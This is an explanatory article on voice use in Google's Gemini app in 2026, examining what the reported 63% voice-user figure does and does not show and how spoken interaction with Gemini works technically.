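# Voice use in the Gemini app in 2026

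## What did Google report about voice in August 2026?

On 11 August 2026 Google announced that more than a billion people were using the Gemini app every month, and that 63% of users "now talk directly to Gemini". The app is Google's AI assistant for the general public. People use it on a phone, in a web browser or on a Mac, and can type their requests or say them aloud in ordinary language. It can answer questions, make pictures, write drafts and, on some phones, complete tasks such as booking a restaurant.

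### The app and its relatives

Google launched the app in March 2023 as an experiment called Bard. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* defines it as an interface to a multimodal large language model. A large language model learns from a vast body of text to predict which words come next, and a multimodal one also handles sound, images and other material. By May 2026, the app had users in 230 countries and more than 70 languages, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026).

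Google uses the name Gemini for both the app and the models that power it, which can cause confusion. Gemini models also run inside Google Search, YouTube and Google's office software, and other companies pay to use them in their own products. Someone who chats with a shop's help desk that runs on a Gemini model has not used the Gemini app and should not be included in its user count.

AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, is also separate from the Gemini app. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Sundar Pichai (2026), chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, reported more than a billion monthly active users for AI Mode and 950 million for the Gemini app. Many people presumably use both, so adding the two numbers would count them twice. AI Mode also takes spoken questions. According to Search Engine Journal (2026), Google reported in May that more than one in six AI Mode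 searches in the United States involved voice, images or video. The Gemini app's figures don't include those searches.

Google Assistant, which Google released in 2016 and which many people know from phones, smart speakers and cars, carries out short spoken commands, such as sending a message or turning on the lights. Google says on a help page for Android Auto, its in-car system, that Gemini will understand the same commands and will also let drivers phrase a request however they like. Google began removing Assistant from Android phones in favour of Gemini in September 2026, a few weeks after the announcement about voice.

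### Three ways of speaking to Gemini

Dictation is the simplest way to talk to Gemini. According to Google's *Get started with the Gemini mobile app*, the user taps a microphone icon and says the question. Software turns the speech into text, which Gemini handles like a typed request. A person who dictates one question has talked to Gemini, though the exchange may otherwise look just like a typed one.

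On an Android phone with the feature switched on, users can say the wake phrase "Hey Google" and then their request instead of tapping, which helps when their hands are busy. The phone's software stays in standby until it detects the phrase, and Google says it sends nothing said during standby to its servers. On many phones, holding down the power button has much the same effect, opening a small Gemini panel over the current app. The panel also has a keyboard, so users can start a request with "Hey Google" and finish it by typing.

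Gemini Live lets the user have a spoken conversation with Gemini in real time and interrupt its replies to add a detail or change the subject. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* suggests using it to rehearse for an interview or think of a present for a friend who is hard to shop for. The user can also turn on the phone's camera or share the screen and talk about what is in view. A conversation can continue while the user does something else on the phone and, if the settings allow it, after the screen locks, but the user can't start one from a locked screen.

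Live used to be somewhat separate from the typed chat, but in May 2026 Google combined them, so a person can type and talk in the same thread. Google's *Gemini Live has entered the chat* gives the example of starting a question on the keyboard and continuing it by voice on the way out of the door. It also says that Live cannot use Gems (versions of Gemini that a user has set up with special instructions), notebooks, or Google's Omni and Lyria models, which generate video and music. To use those, the user has to close the voice screen and return to the text window. The same people therefore often both talk and type to Gemini, sometimes within a single conversation.

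### The post of 11 August 2026

Pichai announced the billion-user milestone. Josh Woodward, the vice president for the Gemini app, posted on X about what Google had learned from those users and what it planned next. In *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what's next*, Li (2026) counted Gemini as the fourteenth Google product to reach a billion users, after others including Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. Google calls Gemini the fastest-growing product in its history.

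Google published the usage figures in a short company post, *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). It discusses voice first, making three statements under the claim that voice "is transforming daily interactions".

Google's main voice figure is that 63% of users now talk directly to Gemini. Google does not define "talk directly", but it most naturally means speaking to the assistant at least once in the period counted, even if the user also types. If the percentage applies to the full billion users, that is about 630 million people. The figure probably covers all three ways of speaking to Gemini, but Google does not confirm this.

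Google adds that the 63% includes more "voice only" users than before, presumably people who speak to Gemini and never type to it. The company does not give the group's current or earlier size.

Google's third statement is that busy parents are 43% more likely to use voice for everyday tasks. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that 43% of busy parents use voice. If 50 in every 100 people in the comparison group used voice for everyday tasks, about 72 in every 100 busy parents would. If only 10 in 100 did, the figure for busy parents would be about 14. Google did not publish a base rate, say whom it compared the parents with, or explain how it identifies busy parents in its data.

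Google also reports in the post that one in five Gemini Live interactions "go beyond voice", with the user sharing a live camera feed or a screen to solve a problem on the spot. Google says this is popular with students and people doing home repairs. Unlike the previous figure, this one counts interactions rather than people, and it covers only Live, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of Gemini's users share a camera feed or screen. It also doesn't show how many people use Live, which would have been more useful for working out what the 63% consists of.

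The rest of the post has less to do with speech:

- Of the requests to do with school, 38% come with an attachment.
- The app produces over 150 million pictures daily.
- More than 100 million active users are on iOS, the iPhone's operating system, which is about a tenth of the total.
- Heavy users of the Mac app send prompts about twice as often as people do elsewhere.
- On Android, Gemini can carry out tasks in more than 40 popular apps, such as booking a ride or reserving a table.

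The last of these needs qualifying because, as Search Engine Journal pointed out, the feature worked only on certain recent phones, for adults, with apps in the United States and South Korea. Google left these limits out of the August post but had printed them in a footnote three weeks earlier.

Search Engine Journal also looked for Google's method and found none. Neither the post nor Woodward's thread explains how Google measured the numbers, over what period, or what makes someone a monthly user. The percentages also have different bases (users, Live interactions, and school requests), so they cannot be added together or ranked against each other. Some coverage claimed much more than Google had. *Gemini Passes 1 Billion Monthly Users* (Whitehead, 2026) called voice "the dominant way people use it" in its headline, but a count of people who ever speak cannot establish that.

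### From 400 million users to a billion

The 63% is a share of Gemini's monthly users, a total that had been growing very fast. A monthly user usually means anyone who uses a product at least once in a month, and Google does its own counting. In *I/O 2026*, his speech at Google's developer conference that May, Pichai (2026) gave a total of more than 900 million, up from 400 million a year before. *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the figure for October 2025, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives the latest figure, from Alphabet's results of 28 October 2026.

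| Date | Monthly users of the Gemini app | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 400 million | Pichai |
| October 2025 | 650 million | Kanchwala |
| Last quarter of 2025 | over 750 million | Search Engine Journal |
| May 2026 | over 900 million | Pichai |
| July 2026 | 950 million | Pichai |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | Google |
| October 2026 | over 1 billion | Rijo |

Google's figures are weak evidence that the Gemini app's growth sped up sharply in the summer of 2026. The app took about two months to go from 900 million to 950 million users, then less than three weeks to add the next 50 million. However, these are all round numbers, and several are only lower bounds. Google's wording also changed, from monthly "active" users in July to monthly users in August, and it did not say whether the August figure used a looser count. By the end of October, Alphabet was reporting more than a billion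 monthly active users to investors.

Outside evidence shows a similar trend, at least for the United States. Comscore, an audience measurement firm, estimated that Gemini received 30% of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants in June 2026, up from 17% in January. Rijo, who reports the estimate, says Comscore did not disclose its panel size or a margin of error.

People were also using the app more heavily. Pichai told the conference that in the year to May 2026, daily requests grew more than sevenfold while monthly users a little more than doubled. Requests per monthly user therefore roughly tripled. He did not separate spoken requests from typed ones, so his figures don't show whether speech accounted for much of the increase.

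### Voice after August

No newer voice share for the Gemini app had turned up in news coverage by early December 2026. Alphabet's October results included a new user count, and Pichai emphasized to analysts that day that people were using the app "to do things" as well as to ask questions. The 63% from August is the most recent figure found, and there is no comparable earlier figure to establish a trend.

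In May, Google said it would soon offer regional dialects, which it described as letting people choose a voice for Gemini that suits them. In August it promised more than 60 of them. Search Engine Journal took this to mean that Gemini would understand more accents, but the first British results fit Google's description better, because they changed how Gemini sounds. *Wey aye, man* (Hall, 2026) reported in November that users could pick regional British voices for the assistant, including Geordie, Scouse and Brummie, the accents of Newcastle, Liverpool and Birmingham.

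## Does the 63% figure show that voice is the main way people use Gemini?

No, the 63% is the share of people who use voice at all. It would be the same whether they spoke nearly all their requests or most of them had tried the microphone only once. Only a count of requests could show whether people make most of them by voice, and Google has not published one.

### Google's wording and the stronger readings

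Google first wrote that 63% of users "now talk directly to Gemini", which was slightly ambiguous because people also say they "talk to" a chatbot when they are typing. Two weeks later, Joshi (2026) clarified in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* that "63% of users talk to Gemini out loud". Joshi, who directs product management for Gemini Live, gave the figure to support the point that speaking a prompt is often the quickest way to get help. This hints that Google counts one-off spoken prompts as well as full Live conversations, but Joshi did not define the figure or name a period either.

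Some coverage drew stronger claims from the figure. Whitehead called voice the dominant way of using the app. Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that trains and advises businesses on AI, wrote that 63% of users "interact through voice, not text", and warned companies against building tools around typing alone. A host of the podcast DX Today said that 63% of users talk to the assistant "rather than typing".

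At least some of the 63% must also type, because Google says that the group includes more "voice only" users. If everyone in the group had given up typing, Google would have had no reason to single those users out.

Typing may even have more users than voice. If every user types, speaks or does both, then everyone except voice-only users types at least once. For example, if 10% of users only used voice, the other 90% would type, and there would be a stronger case for calling typing dominant than for calling voice dominant at 63%. Voice would have more users than typing only if more than 37% of users never typed, and Google has not given that share.

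Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* makes a similar mistake in reporting that one in five people use a camera or screen share with Gemini. Google's figure was one in five Gemini Live interactions, and a fairly small group of people who often share their screens could account for all of those.

### Share of users and share of requests

Suppose 1,000 people each send Gemini 20 requests in a month, or 20,000 in total. Of these people, 630 speak to Gemini at least once and 370 only type. If each of the 630 speaks 3 requests and types the other 17, then 1,890 requests are spoken, or 9.5% of the total. If each speaks 18 and types 2, then 11,340 are spoken, or 57%. In both cases Google could truthfully report that 63% of users talk to Gemini.

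| Requests each voice user speaks, out of 20 | Spoken requests, out of 20,000 | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 3% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 6,300 | 31.5% |
| 16 | 10,080 | 50.4% |
| 18 | 11,340 | 57% |
| 20 | 12,600 | 63% |

Voice users in this example have to speak 16 of their 20 requests before speech overtakes typing, which is far more than occasional use. Even if they spoke every request, speech would make up only 63% of all requests, because the other 370 people only type.

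The example assumes that everybody sends the same number of requests, which real users don't. If voice users were twice as active as the rest, with 40 requests each, they would have to speak only 26 of the 40 for speech to reach half of all requests. If they were half as active, with 10 requests each, they would send 6,300 of the 13,700 requests, or 46%, so speech would stay in the minority even if they spoke every request.

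It is hard to guess which of these is closer to the truth. Heavy users have more occasions to try the microphone, which would tend to make voice users the more active group. But the user total also includes many people who hardly use the app. The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* cites the technology site Ars Technica's point that the billion includes anyone who used Gemini "only once in the past month". If that one use was a spoken question, the person counts as a voice user, and presumably a voice-only user, but has added just one request to the total number of requests.

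A small group could also make most of the spoken requests. If 100 of the 630 voice users spoke all 20 of their requests and the other 530 spoke one each, speech would make up 2,530 requests, or 13% of the total. Those 100 people would use the app only by voice, while everyone else would rarely or never speak to it. An app designer would want to know about both groups but couldn't infer this split from either the 63% or the 13%.

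### What Google left undefined

The longer the period Google counts, the more people will have spoken to Gemini at least once. In another invented case, every user has the same 3.3% chance of speaking to Gemini on any given day. About 3% of them speak on a single day, 21% over a week and 63% over 30 days. In reality, some people speak every day and others never do, so the gap between the daily and monthly shares is probably smaller. The Next Web reports that the number of daily users tripled in a year, so Google does track daily use and could publish a daily voice share next to a monthly one.

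Google also left these points open:

- **How it measured the share.** It may have counted from the app's records or asked a sample of users. A survey would depend on what people remember and on what they take "talk" to mean.
- **What counts as talking.** Besides using the microphone button, the wake phrase and Live, people can dictate with the microphone on their phone's own keyboard. This passes finished text to the app, and Google may count it as typing. It is also unclear whether a request counts when the phone mistakes other talk for the wake phrase.
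- **Which devices count.** Typing is easy on a laptop and dangerous at the wheel. Including Gemini in cars would push the voice share up, and including the website probably pulls it down.
- **What the share was before.** The words "now" and "more" suggest a rise, but Google gave no earlier number, and Joshi's post two weeks later repeated the same 63%.

Even an earlier figure would not be enough to show that existing users had changed their habits. The app's monthly users more than doubled in the fifteen months to August 2026, so most of the people counted that August may not have been users at the start. The voice share could have risen just because the new users like to speak.

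The 43% figure compares busy parents with an unnamed group, which could be all users, people without children, or parents whom Google considers less busy. The claim would mean something different in each case. It would also be hard to tell whether busy parents prefer voice or just have more everyday tasks. Parents who ask Gemini about more meals, school events and shopping lists than other people have more chances to ask aloud, so more of them would use voice for such things even if they liked speaking no more than anyone else.

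### Google's large study of requests

Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights* reports that more than one in six AI Mode requests use voice, images or video. This is a share of requests, not users, and the share for voice alone, which Google does not give, must be lower. The figure can't be used to estimate voice use in the Gemini app, because people may well speak less to a search page than to an assistant. It does show that Google can sort requests by input type.

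The most promising source on the app itself is *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which Google released on 23 July 2026, less than three weeks before the post about voice. ATLAS, short for Activity, Task, Landscape, and Adoption Study, analysed 14.65 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026 to find out which jobs and household activities people use AI for. It is based on requests and conversations, the kind of evidence the 63% figure lacks, rather than on a count of users.

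About a third of the interactions came from the Gemini app, including both the website and the phone apps. Another third came from AI Mode, and the rest came from the Gemini API, which software developers use to send requests to Gemini models. The researchers chose this equal split, so it does not measure the app's popularity. They later weighted their results to match how much people use each product. For the app, one interaction means a whole conversation, which can contain many requests.

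Software first removed personal details from each conversation. A Gemini model then labeled the conversation as work or non-work and wrote a short summary, and a clustering program grouped similar summaries. The researchers matched the resulting clusters, about 550,000 in all, to official American lists of occupations and daily activities. They did not keep the text of the conversations in the final dataset, so nobody can search that dataset for signs of speech in the original wording.

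Iscenko and colleagues do not report how much input was spoken. They recorded each conversation's country, language and number of turns, and whether it was "multimodal", by which they mean images and video. A dictated request would presumably look the same as a typed one in this data. *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026), a shorter account of the main results, does not mention voice either.

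Even if the researchers had marked which queries were spoken, their sampling would still have been a problem. They left out queries of fewer than 10 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Ten tokens is roughly seven or eight English words. "Set a timer for ten minutes" has six words, and "turn off the kitchen lights" has five. This rule would probably remove many of the short commands that people speak to a phone, though that is an inference the researchers don't discuss.

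The same rule would remove short typed queries, such as "capital of Peru". The sample would therefore contain too little speech overall only if people speak more of the very short requests than they type, which is unknown. The effect would also vary by language. Iscenko and colleagues note that text in non-Western languages tends to need more tokens per word, so a command that falls below the limit in English might exceed it in another language. English accounts for only about a third of the conversations in the app and AI Mode.

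The topics of the conversations are very weak, indirect evidence of how much people speak to Gemini. Across the app and AI Mode together, leisure and socializing accounted for 26.4% of conversations, education for 20.7%, household activities for 11% and travelling for 2.7%. In the United States, cooking and cleaning made up a much smaller share of non-work conversations than of people's time. One might expect more conversations about these chores if most requests came from people with their hands full, but the 10-token rule would have removed many cooking requests, such as timers and quick questions about quantities. People can also ask about homework aloud.

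### Do longer Live conversations change the answer?

Use can also be measured by time instead of requests. If spoken conversations last much longer than typed ones, voice could take up most of the time people spend with Gemini while accounting for a minority of conversations. Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*, published in May 2025, says that Live conversations are "five times longer than text-based conversations on average", but Google did not say whether it was counting minutes, turns or words. PhoneArena (2025) repeated Google's claim as people spending five times longer in Live, which is one possible meaning.

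It matters a lot whether conversations are measured in time, turns or words. A spoken conversation could last several times as long as a typed one without containing any more, because a reader can skim an answer in seconds while a listener has to wait for the voice to get through it. People may also need more turns to get the same help in speech, since they interrupt and take things a piece at a time. Five times as many words would be the strongest evidence that people do more in Live, though some of those words might be spent repeating things that Gemini had misheard.

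People also choose Live for particular purposes. Google's examples in the post were repairing a broken appliance and getting shopping advice, which can take a while in any medium. Someone who only wants to know the weather can use the microphone button or the wake phrase, and that short exchange would not lower the average for Live. To find out whether speech itself makes conversations longer, Google would have to compare people doing the same task by voice and by keyboard.

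If the ratio were exactly five to one in minutes and every conversation were either typed or in Live, Live would need to account for one conversation in six to take up half of the total time. If it accounted for one in twenty, it would take up about 21%. Google has never said what share of the app's conversations take place in Live, so the ratio doesn't show whether voice accounts for most of the time.

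The claim is also old for a product that changes so quickly. Google made it fifteen months before the 63% figure, in the post announcing free camera and screen sharing in Live for everyone on Android phones and iPhones. Since May 2026, people have been able to type and talk in the same thread, which makes it harder to separate Live conversations from typed ones. A new measurement could give quite a different result.

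### What data would answer the question?

The most useful number would be the share of all Gemini app requests that people speak in a stated month, with a clear definition of speaking. The published figures are compatible with a share above 50%, which would make Whitehead's headline right, at least by volume. They are also compatible with a share near 10%, which would mean that most people use voice occasionally in an app they mainly type into.

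That number would still not show whether a few people who talk a lot account for most of the speech. Google could settle this by publishing the share of users who speak more requests than they type, along with the size of the voice-only group. Separate figures for dictation, the wake phrase and Live would also show whether the app's billion users have many spoken conversations with it or mostly use the microphone to avoid typing. For Live, Google should report the minutes and the number of turns separately.

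The figures would need to cover phones, computers and cars separately, since a rise in the total might only mean that more people had Gemini in their cars. To show that voice "is transforming daily interactions", Google would also have to publish the same figures for an earlier month, ideally for people who were already using the app then.

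## How does talking to Gemini work?

A spoken question such as "Hey Google, how long should I boil these eggs?" can reach Gemini in two ways. In a speech pipeline, separate systems turn the speech into text, write an answer and read it aloud. In Gemini Live, a native audio model processes the sound directly and produces speech. The method affects how soon the answer starts and whether the speaker's tone can influence it, though someone asking about eggs may hardly notice the difference.

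### The speech pipeline

Software on the phone first checks incoming sound for the wake phrase. According to Google's help page, written when Google Assistant still handled this step, the phone also checks who is speaking. A feature called Voice Match compares the voice with a model that Google builds from clips the owner records during setup. The phone stores this model but may briefly send it to Google's servers, along with the audio of the wake phrase, to make the comparison. If the voice matches, the phone sends the request. A noise that sounds like "Hey Google" can set off the same process, and a similar voice or a recording can pass the voice check. Tapping the microphone icon skips both checks.

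Speech recognition then turns the request into text. In August 2026, Google began replacing its earlier recognition model, Chirp 3, with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue*). The change covers the Gemini app, Google's phone keyboard Gboard and several other products. The new model accepts text as well as audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026). The text can supply context, which presumably helps it recognize names and unusual words.

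The language model writes an answer to the transcribed question, and speech synthesis turns that answer into sound. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of technical summaries, includes two text-to-speech models, although the Gemini app may use something else.

Each step adds to the wait. In an invented example, the system waits 0.7 seconds to confirm that a cook has finished speaking, and recognition takes another 0.2 seconds. The language model then takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first words, and synthesis takes 0.2 seconds to turn them into speech. The cook hears nothing for 1.6 seconds, and nearly half of that time is spent confirming that the cook has finished.

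The wait gets much longer if each system has to finish before the next one starts. If the language model takes four seconds to write a full answer, for example, the spoken reply would be delayed by at least that long. A pipeline can avoid most of this delay by transcribing while the person is still talking and reading out the first sentence while the model writes the rest.

A transcript also drops almost everything about the request except its words. "I'm fine" looks the same whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears. Punctuation can preserve a little of this, such as the rising tone that makes "you're closed on Mondays" a question. Some tools deliberately remove more. Rambler, a Gboard feature that uses Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, turns long-winded speech into tidy text without the "um"s, according to *Google Gemini Live 大幅升級* (何, 2026). That is welcome in an email, but hesitation can show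 that people aren't sure what they are asking for. If the recognition software mishears a word, the language model has no audio to check.

### One model for sound in and sound out

A native audio model processes sound much as a language model processes text, so it doesn't need a transcript. Google explains how this works mainly to developers, who can use its real-time voice models through a service called the Live API. The Gemini app probably works in much the same way.

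The microphone signal starts as a list of numbers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* specifies 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second for incoming audio and 24,000 for Gemini's voice. At two bytes per measurement, one second of the cook's speech takes up 32,000 bytes, far too much for a language model to process number by number. An encoder therefore compresses each short stretch of sound into a much smaller number of tokens, which work like the tokens in a text model but represent sound. The model uses these tokens to produce its reply, which a decoder turns into a sound wave.

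The open-source model MiniCPM-o 4.5 shows one way of doing this in more detail. Kim (2026), in *EgoVoice*, used it to build an assistant that coaches people through physical tasks. The model works in steps of one second:

1. It takes in one second of sound and one video frame, and adds the resulting tokens to its record of the session.
2. It outputs a marker for either listening or speaking.
3. If the marker is for speaking, it writes the next few words of its reply.
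4. A smaller decoder uses the model's internal state at each piece of text to produce speech tokens, which other software converts into sound.

The model still generates text when it responds, but it never has to reduce the user's speech to a transcript. Gemini may work differently internally. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model card for an earlier Live model, confirms that this model took in audio, images, video and text and produced audio and text.

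Google Cloud says that using a single model greatly reduces delay. It also says that a model working from raw audio can pick up tone, emotion and pace, and can respond more gently to a caller who sounds stressed. Both claims are plausible given how the system works, but they come from a page that promotes the service to businesses.

Streaming also saves time. The Live API keeps one connection open for the whole conversation and sends sound both ways over it. The servers can start processing "how long should I" before the cook says "eggs", and the phone can start playing the answer before the model has finished generating it.

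Gemini Live still uses transcripts to some extent. The Live API can return the text of both sides of a conversation, and McNeal lists Gemini Live among the products that use the new transcription model. Live now shares a thread with typed chat, so the transcript presumably provides the written record there, while the model answers from the audio.

When a user interrupts an answer, for example to say "no, soft-boiled," Gemini has to stop talking. Remote OpenClaw's *Gemini Live API Development Skill*, which reposts Google's instructions for developers, says the system detects interruptions through voice activity detection, software that tells speech from silence and other sounds. If the phone has received more of the answer than it has played, it has to discard the rest. The system should also keep track of how much was played, or Gemini may later refer to advice the user never heard. The phone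 also needs to filter Gemini's voice out of the microphone signal, since otherwise Gemini could interrupt itself.

### How does Gemini tell that someone has finished?

Detecting the end of a turn is difficult because people pause mid-sentence. By default, the Live API also uses voice activity detection for this, according to *Gemini Live API*, a guide from LiveKit, which makes software for building voice apps. In the simplest version, the system treats the turn as over after a certain length of silence.

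Any fixed wait before the system responds involves a compromise. Suppose a user says, "Remind me to call," thinks for 0.8 seconds, and adds "the dentist". If the system waits only half a second, it cuts the user off and asks whom to call. If it waits a second and a half, it gets the whole request, but it also delays its answer to "What time is it?" by a second and a half. A short wait suits quick commands, while people who think aloud, stutter or are speaking a second language need a longer one. The same person may want both within a minute.

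Developers can replace the default with a model trained to recognize the end of a turn, and LiveKit offers one. Such a model can use more evidence than silence. For example, the words "remind me to call" are unfinished, and a falling pitch often marks the end of a statement. The system can answer quickly after a complete sentence and wait longer after an incomplete one. It will still make mistakes, because "book a table for four" sounds complete until the speaker adds "no, five".

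The detector can mistake background noise for speech. A running tap may keep it from registering the silence that should end the user's turn, so Gemini answers late. A slammed drawer may make it stop Gemini in the middle of an answer. To prevent such false triggers, Kim removed the background noise from recordings before testing Google's and OpenAI's voice systems on them.

Other people's voices are a harder problem because they are also speech. When a child in the kitchen asks for a snack, a basic detector can't tell that the child isn't talking to Gemini. Google's proactive audio feature is meant to make the model respond only to requests directed at the device, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*. LiveKit told developers moving to the later 3.1 Flash Live to remove the setting, but Google Cloud lists the feature again for Gemini 3.8 Live. Google DeepMind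 claims in *Live dialogue* that the newest models can tell direct engagement from background chatter. Even a person in the room would sometimes have to guess, since "Is this done yet?" could be a question for Gemini or for whoever else is cooking.

### Camera and screen

With the camera on, the cook can ask "how long for these?" and the model can work out from the picture that "these" are eggs, and perhaps how large they are. The Live API takes in video as a series of still photos, one JPEG per second. That is enough for a label, a broken appliance or a pan of eggs. But the model will miss a warning light that flashes only between frames, and it gets little information about fast movement.

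Like the sound, the images become tokens in the record of the conversation, so the model can connect a spoken "this" with what the camera showed at the time. The images also take up space in that record. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live could handle about 128,000 tokens at once, so a long session with the camera on would eventually have to drop or condense its earlier parts. When testing an older Gemini model, Kim turned on a setting that compresses the record, although the sessions averaged only about four and a half minutes.

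A shared screen probably enters the conversation in the same way. The instructions that Remote OpenClaw reposts mention sending "camera/screen frames alongside audio". If Gemini Live does this too, the model gets a picture of the screen, not the underlying file or web page. It would have to read text from the image, and it couldn't see the part of an article below the screen until the user scrolled down.

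何 reports that users of the Mac app can combine spoken requests with what is on the screen to summarize a file on the computer, move text between apps or create a picture where the cursor is. Some of these tasks must involve opening files or inserting text as well as interpreting images.

Google says that Live also shows maps, weather cards and photos during a conversation. A week's forecast is much easier to take in from a card than from a voice reading out seven temperatures.

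### Which model does Gemini Live use?

The best available evidence suggests that, in late 2026, Gemini Live runs on Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. Li (2026) reported this in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* on 15 September, the day Google announced the model. Google DeepMind's list of model cards, which has entries up to 5 November, shows no newer Live model.

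Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had powered Gemini Live from March until only about three weeks earlier, when Gemini Live switched to a model called Gemini 3.5 Live. The 63% figure came out before both upgrades, so they can't have contributed to it.

*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented two models. In its *Live API capabilities guide*, Google recommends 3.8 Live for most conversations that need quick replies, and Extended Thinking for those that need more reasoning in the background. Google seems to have given the Gemini app Extended Thinking, the version meant for harder questions.

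The new models talk during some of the time they spend reasoning. They can reason and speak at once, and can run a search or another tool in the background while the conversation continues, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*. They may start with a phrase such as "let me check that", which shortens the silence and reassures users that Gemini has received the question. Users may still have to wait just as long for the answer.

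The clearest response-time figures are for 3.1 Flash Live. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reports results for the model at two settings from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The accuracy figures come from Big Bench Audio, a test of 1,000 recorded questions.

| Setting of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
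| Minimal thinking | 0.96 seconds | 70.5% |
| High thinking | 2.98 seconds | 95.9% |

The setting that gave better answers took about three times as long to respond, and a three-second silence is noticeable in a conversation. It raised the model's score from 26.8% to 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations in which speakers correct themselves. These results don't show which setting the Gemini app used, and a weak phone connection would lengthen the delay with either one.

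Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 97.7% on Big Bench Audio, slightly above the old model on its high setting. The score doesn't measure how fast either model answers.

The new models can understand and speak 97 languages and switch between them during a conversation, Wheatley reports. A Gemini 2.5 model for the Live API offered voices in 24 languages. The figure of 97 is for the models, and Gemini Live may support fewer. The figure also doesn't measure how well the models handle each language. In August, Google warned that a related model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, could have trouble identifying the language when speakers had non-native accents or switched languages quickly.

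### Does Gemini speak up without being asked?

In a paper published in October 2026, Kim tested whether AI voice systems could offer help without being asked, as a good cooking teacher would by warning that a pan was about to boil over. The test used 170 recordings, almost 13 hours in total, of people doing practical tasks such as assembling furniture. Each person wore a head-mounted camera while a human instructor talked them through the work. The AI systems received the video, the person's speech and written instructions for the task, but not the instructor's voice.

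The instructors spoke about 12 times per session. The Gemini model spoke once every four sessions on average, and two OpenAI models did little better. Kim counted a remark as well timed if it began no more than 2.5 seconds before or 1.5 seconds after one of the instructor's.

| System | Remarks per session | Share of the instructor's remarks matched in time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, through the Live API | 0.25 | 1.9% |
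| OpenAI gpt-realtime-2 | 0.79 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI gpt-realtime | 0.94 | 2.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, before extra training | 4.85 | 10.8% |

Kim's explanation is that the Google and OpenAI systems wait until they detect speech, and people who are busy with their hands say very little. Gemini had proactive audio switched on, but Google describes that feature as mostly determining which speech Gemini should respond to. It helps Gemini stay quiet when people talk to each other, and does little for someone who isn't talking.

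MiniCPM-o 4.5 decides every second whether to listen or speak, so it doesn't depend on the user's voice in this way. It spoke far more often, but only 30% of its remarks were useful guidance. Many others just described the scene, such as "The person is unscrewing the leg". After Kim trained it on recordings of instructors, the version tuned for timing matched only 28.5% of the instructors' remarks.

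Kim also tested a speech pipeline built around a text model, assuming that its stages added no delay. In 62% of the well-timed cases where the instructor was prompting an action, the pipeline was still talking when the person began the action. The two trained versions of MiniCPM-o were still talking in between 24% and 28% of such cases. The pipeline's remarks were about twice as long, so they took longer to say even with no processing delay.

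Kim tested an older Gemini model, which came before 3.1 Flash Live, 3.5 Live and 3.8 Live, and used the Live API instead of the app. Google Cloud lists voice activity detection as a feature of 3.8 Live too, so the current model may also tend to wait for the user. The sessions were recordings, so nobody could respond to the advice or ask a follow-up question, which would normally have given Gemini Live something to answer.

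## Which changes could have brought so many Gemini users to voice?

The most likely main cause is that Gemini replaced Google Assistant on many Android phones, so people who were used to saying "Hey Google" began talking to Gemini. The evidence for this is circumstantial, because Google didn't give a cause when it published the 63% figure. It also didn't give an earlier figure, so the share may have risen sharply or hardly at all.

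A change to the app can raise the share of users who use voice by getting people who only typed to speak at least once, or by attracting new users who speak. Getting existing voice users to speak more often does not affect the share.

The app gained about 600 million monthly users between May 2025 and August 2026, so the habits of new users matter a great deal. Suppose half of the original 400 million users spoke to Gemini, and none of them left or changed their habits. Then 430 million of the new users, or 72%, would have to speak to it for the total to reach 630 million voice users. A good explanation therefore has to account for why so many new users talk to the app, as well as why people who used to type might have started talking.

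### Gemini takes over from Google Assistant

Someone who has set kitchen timers with "Hey Google" for years will probably keep saying it after Gemini replaces the phone's old assistant. That person becomes a Gemini user and a voice user without deciding to try an AI chatbot. If they never open the app to type, they are also a voice-only user, which might explain why Google has seen that group grow.

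At first, people had to choose to switch to Gemini. Bayton, a reference site on Android's system apps, explains that after Google renamed Bard as Gemini, users of newer Android versions could make it their default assistant, so that the wake phrase and the assistant gesture opened Gemini. In August 2024, VentureBeat reported that holding the power button also opened Gemini, and that it could answer questions about what was on the screen.

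On 14 March 2025, Google announced in *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* (Marquardt, 2025) that most phones would lose Assistant later that year, making the switch to Gemini compulsory. Google said that "millions" of people had already switched. Gemini had also gained some of the features users requested most, such as playing music, setting timers and carrying out actions from the lock screen. People often use their voice for these tasks, so Assistant users would have had good reason not to switch until Gemini could do them.

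Users still on Assistant would start seeing a prompt to upgrade, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini replacing Google Assistant on Android phones later in 2025* (2025). Phones with Android 9 or earlier and less than 2 GB of memory would keep Assistant.

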